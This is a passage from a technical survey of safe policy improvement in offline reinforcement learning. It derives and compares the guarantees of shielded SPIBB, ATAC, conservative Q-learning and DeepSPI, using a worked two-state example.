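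Galesloot and colleagues build their *shield*, which blocks actions that could be too dangerous, from the same kind of counts. They use the log to put an interval around every transition probability, with a half-width of

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted error probability divided by the number of possible transitions. They assess each action by its worst case within these intervals, assuming the best decisions afterwards, and SPIBB chooses among the actions that the shield leaves available.

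With 400 possible transitions and a total error probability of 0.05, the half-width is 0.49 after 20 visits and 0.07 after 1,000. The data behind a shield therefore reveal little about a rarely tried action except that its worst case is bad. Galesloot and colleagues report better average and worst-case returns than unshielded SPIBB on most of four benchmarks, especially with small logs. Their method requires knowing which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. It limits the risk from each state onwards but not the total risk from the start, because it ignores risk already taken. The improvement guarantee applies within the shielded problem, which matters if the baseline uses actions that the shield removes.

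### Pessimism about the difference

Scholl and colleagues distinguish algorithms that restrict the policy, like SPIBB, from algorithms that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. One of the latter, R-MIN, gives any state-action pair with too few visits the worst possible value. In the two-state example with 100 episodes and a threshold of 20, it treats $b$ as worthless and always chooses $a$. The return is 1, slightly below the baseline's 1.062, because R-MIN doesn't account for what the baseline gains by sometimes choosing $b$.

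The same distinction exists for methods with learned critics. Xie and others (2021) choose the policy with the highest worst-case return among critics that are consistent with the data. The Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC) of Cheng and colleagues is instead pessimistic about the *difference* from $\mu$, much as Petrik and colleagues are with transition models. For a critic $f$, let

$$\ell(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],\qquad B(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\mu}\Big[\big(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\big)^2(s,a)\Big].$$

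The quantity $\ell$ is the improvement that the critic predicts, scaled by $1-\gamma$, and $B$ is its squared Bellman error. ATAC solves

$$\max_\pi\;\ell(\pi,f_\pi),\qquad f_\pi=\arg\min_f\big[\ell(\pi,f)+\beta B(\pi,f)\big],$$

where $\beta\ge0$ sets how closely the critic must agree with the data.

The mirrored form of the performance-difference lemma explains why the result is safe. If $f=Q^\pi$, then $\ell$ is the true improvement times $1-\gamma$ and the Bellman error is zero. The minimum over all critics cannot be higher than the value at this one, so

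$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big)=\ell(\pi,Q^\pi)\ge\ell(\pi,f_\pi)+\beta B(\pi,f_\pi)\ge\ell(\pi,f_\pi).$$

ATAC therefore maximises a lower bound on the improvement. When $\pi=\mu$, the logged actions are samples from the policy itself, so $\ell(\mu,f)=0$ for every critic. The policy that maximises the bound must then score at least zero, so it cannot be worse than $\mu$.

The argument works for every $\beta\ge0$. At $\beta=0$, the critic need not fit the rewards, and if it can be any function of the state and action, it penalises every departure from $\mu$ in the logged states, so the algorithm imitates $\mu$. A large $\beta$ keeps the critic close to $Q^\pi$ and leaves more room for improvement. In the two-state example, the harmful candidate's true change in return is $-0.638$, so its score is at most $-0.0638$ for any $\beta$. The class of critics may still contain the mistaken one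 that assigns $d$ a value of 2.2, but the minimisation will not select it over the true $Q^\pi$.

With $N$ independent logged transitions, the inequalities hold only approximately. Write $\Lambda=\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)$ for finite classes $\mathcal F$ of critics and $\Pi$ of policies. Standard concentration arguments then give a slack of order

$$\zeta\approx\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\bigg(V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{N}}+\beta V_{\max}^2\frac{\Lambda}{N}\bigg).$$

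The second term appears because the estimated Bellman error of the true $Q^\pi$ is small but not zero. The slack disappears with more data as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than $N$. For the grid's values of $\gamma$ and $V_{\max}$, with $\Lambda=25$ and small $\beta$, a slack of 0.1 requires about a million transitions, ignoring constants. That is the total for the whole log, whereas SPIBB requires 33 million visits to each state-action pair.

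The safety argument assumes that the policy class contains $\mu$, that the critic class contains $Q^\pi$ for every candidate $\pi$, and that the optimiser solves the problems over both classes. Only the search for a better policy requires coverage beyond that of $\mu$, and the usual analysis of that search also assumes Bellman completeness.

The condition on the critics is the hardest to check. Suppose the critic must assign $c$ and $d$ the same value, although the policy can give them different probabilities. With a large $\beta$, the critic assigns both their average logged value of 1.8 and assigns $b$ a value of 1.62. Always choosing $b$ then appears to gain 0.558 whatever the policy does in $s_1$, so ATAC may return a policy that chooses $d$ and earns nothing. Such errors are less obvious with neural networks, but still possible.

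### The bound for conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and others (2020), lowers the critic's values for the new policy's actions and raises them for the logged ones. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q-\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

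where $\mathcal D$ is the log. If we can set the critic's value separately for each pair, holding the target fixed and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\Big).$$

CQL thus fines the policy for choosing an action more often than $\mu$ did. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the fine in a state is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(s)$ between $\pi$ and $\mu$. Maximising CQL's estimated return is therefore the same as maximising

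$$\hat J(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat d^\pi}\big[\chi^2(s)\big],$$

where the hats mark quantities in the model estimated from the log. The fine is zero at $\pi=\mu$. In the estimated model, the best policy therefore beats $\mu$ by at least the amount of its fine, for any $\alpha\ge0$.

Kumar and others add the cost of errors in that model. Their guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi)\ge J(\mu)-\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat d^\pi}\Bigg[\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,(\chi^2(s)+1)}{N(s)}}\Bigg]+\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat d^\pi}\big[\chi^2(s)\big],$$

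with $N(s)$ the number of logged visits to $s$ and $C$ a constant that depends on the rewards and $\delta$. Like SPIBB's bound, it subtracts a sampling error and adds back a gain in the estimated model. But SPIBB enforces a minimum count for each pair it changes, while CQL's error depends on the counts in whichever states the new policy visits. A policy that often goes where $\mu$ rarely went gets a weak guarantee. The bound is also loose near $\mu$, because the sampling error does not vanish when the two policies are equal.

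ATAC's argument covers general critic classes under the conditions above, whereas this bound assumes a table of states and actions. Both allow a range of penalty weights, but a high weight can prevent CQL from improving much. In the two-state example, always choosing $b$ and then $c$ receives a total penalty of $9.1\alpha$. With $\alpha$ above 0.081, CQL estimates the best policy's return to be lower than $\mu$'s.

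Kim and Oh try to reduce this excess pessimism by training the critic on several logged steps at a time. The critic then estimates the value of a mixture that follows $\mu$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi$ otherwise, so a milder penalty is enough. They prove that this mixture is at least as good as $\mu$, although the main statement leaves out sampling error. This guarantee does not imply that $\pi$ would be safe by itself. They also report that their method is less sensitive than CQL to the choice of $\alpha$.

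### Extending the idea to learned world models

DeepSPI, the algorithm of Delgrange and colleagues, applies safe policy improvement to agents that continue to collect data. The agent learns a compact representation of its observations and a *world model* that predicts transitions and rewards in that representation. The model may be accurate on average over the current policy's states but badly wrong elsewhere. In one of their examples, the current policy almost never enters a region where the true rewards are negative. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, so the policy that is optimal under the model goes directly to that region.

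The representation can also cause harm when the model's rewards are correct. Suppose it merges two states, and the agent arrives in the second with a small probability $\epsilon$. A certain action earns $+2$ in the first state and $-2/\epsilon$ in the second. Under the current policy, which rarely takes this action, the two states have almost the same value, so merging them seems harmless. If the agent discovers the reward of 2 and starts taking the action in both states, its expected return becomes

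$$(1-\epsilon)\times2-\epsilon\times\frac{2}{\epsilon}=-2\epsilon,$$

which is worse than before.

DeepSPI limits how much any action ratio can change in one update. This limit was shown earlier to guarantee steady improvement in finite problems with exact advantages. Delgrange and colleagues show that it also bounds the world model's errors under the new policy, provided the model's prediction losses are small on the current policy's data. An update that improves the policy in the model then also improves it in the real environment, up to an error that depends on those losses. Unlike an offline method, DeepSPI can measure the losses again on new data after each update. On 57 Atari games, it matched or exceeded PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method that learns a similar model.
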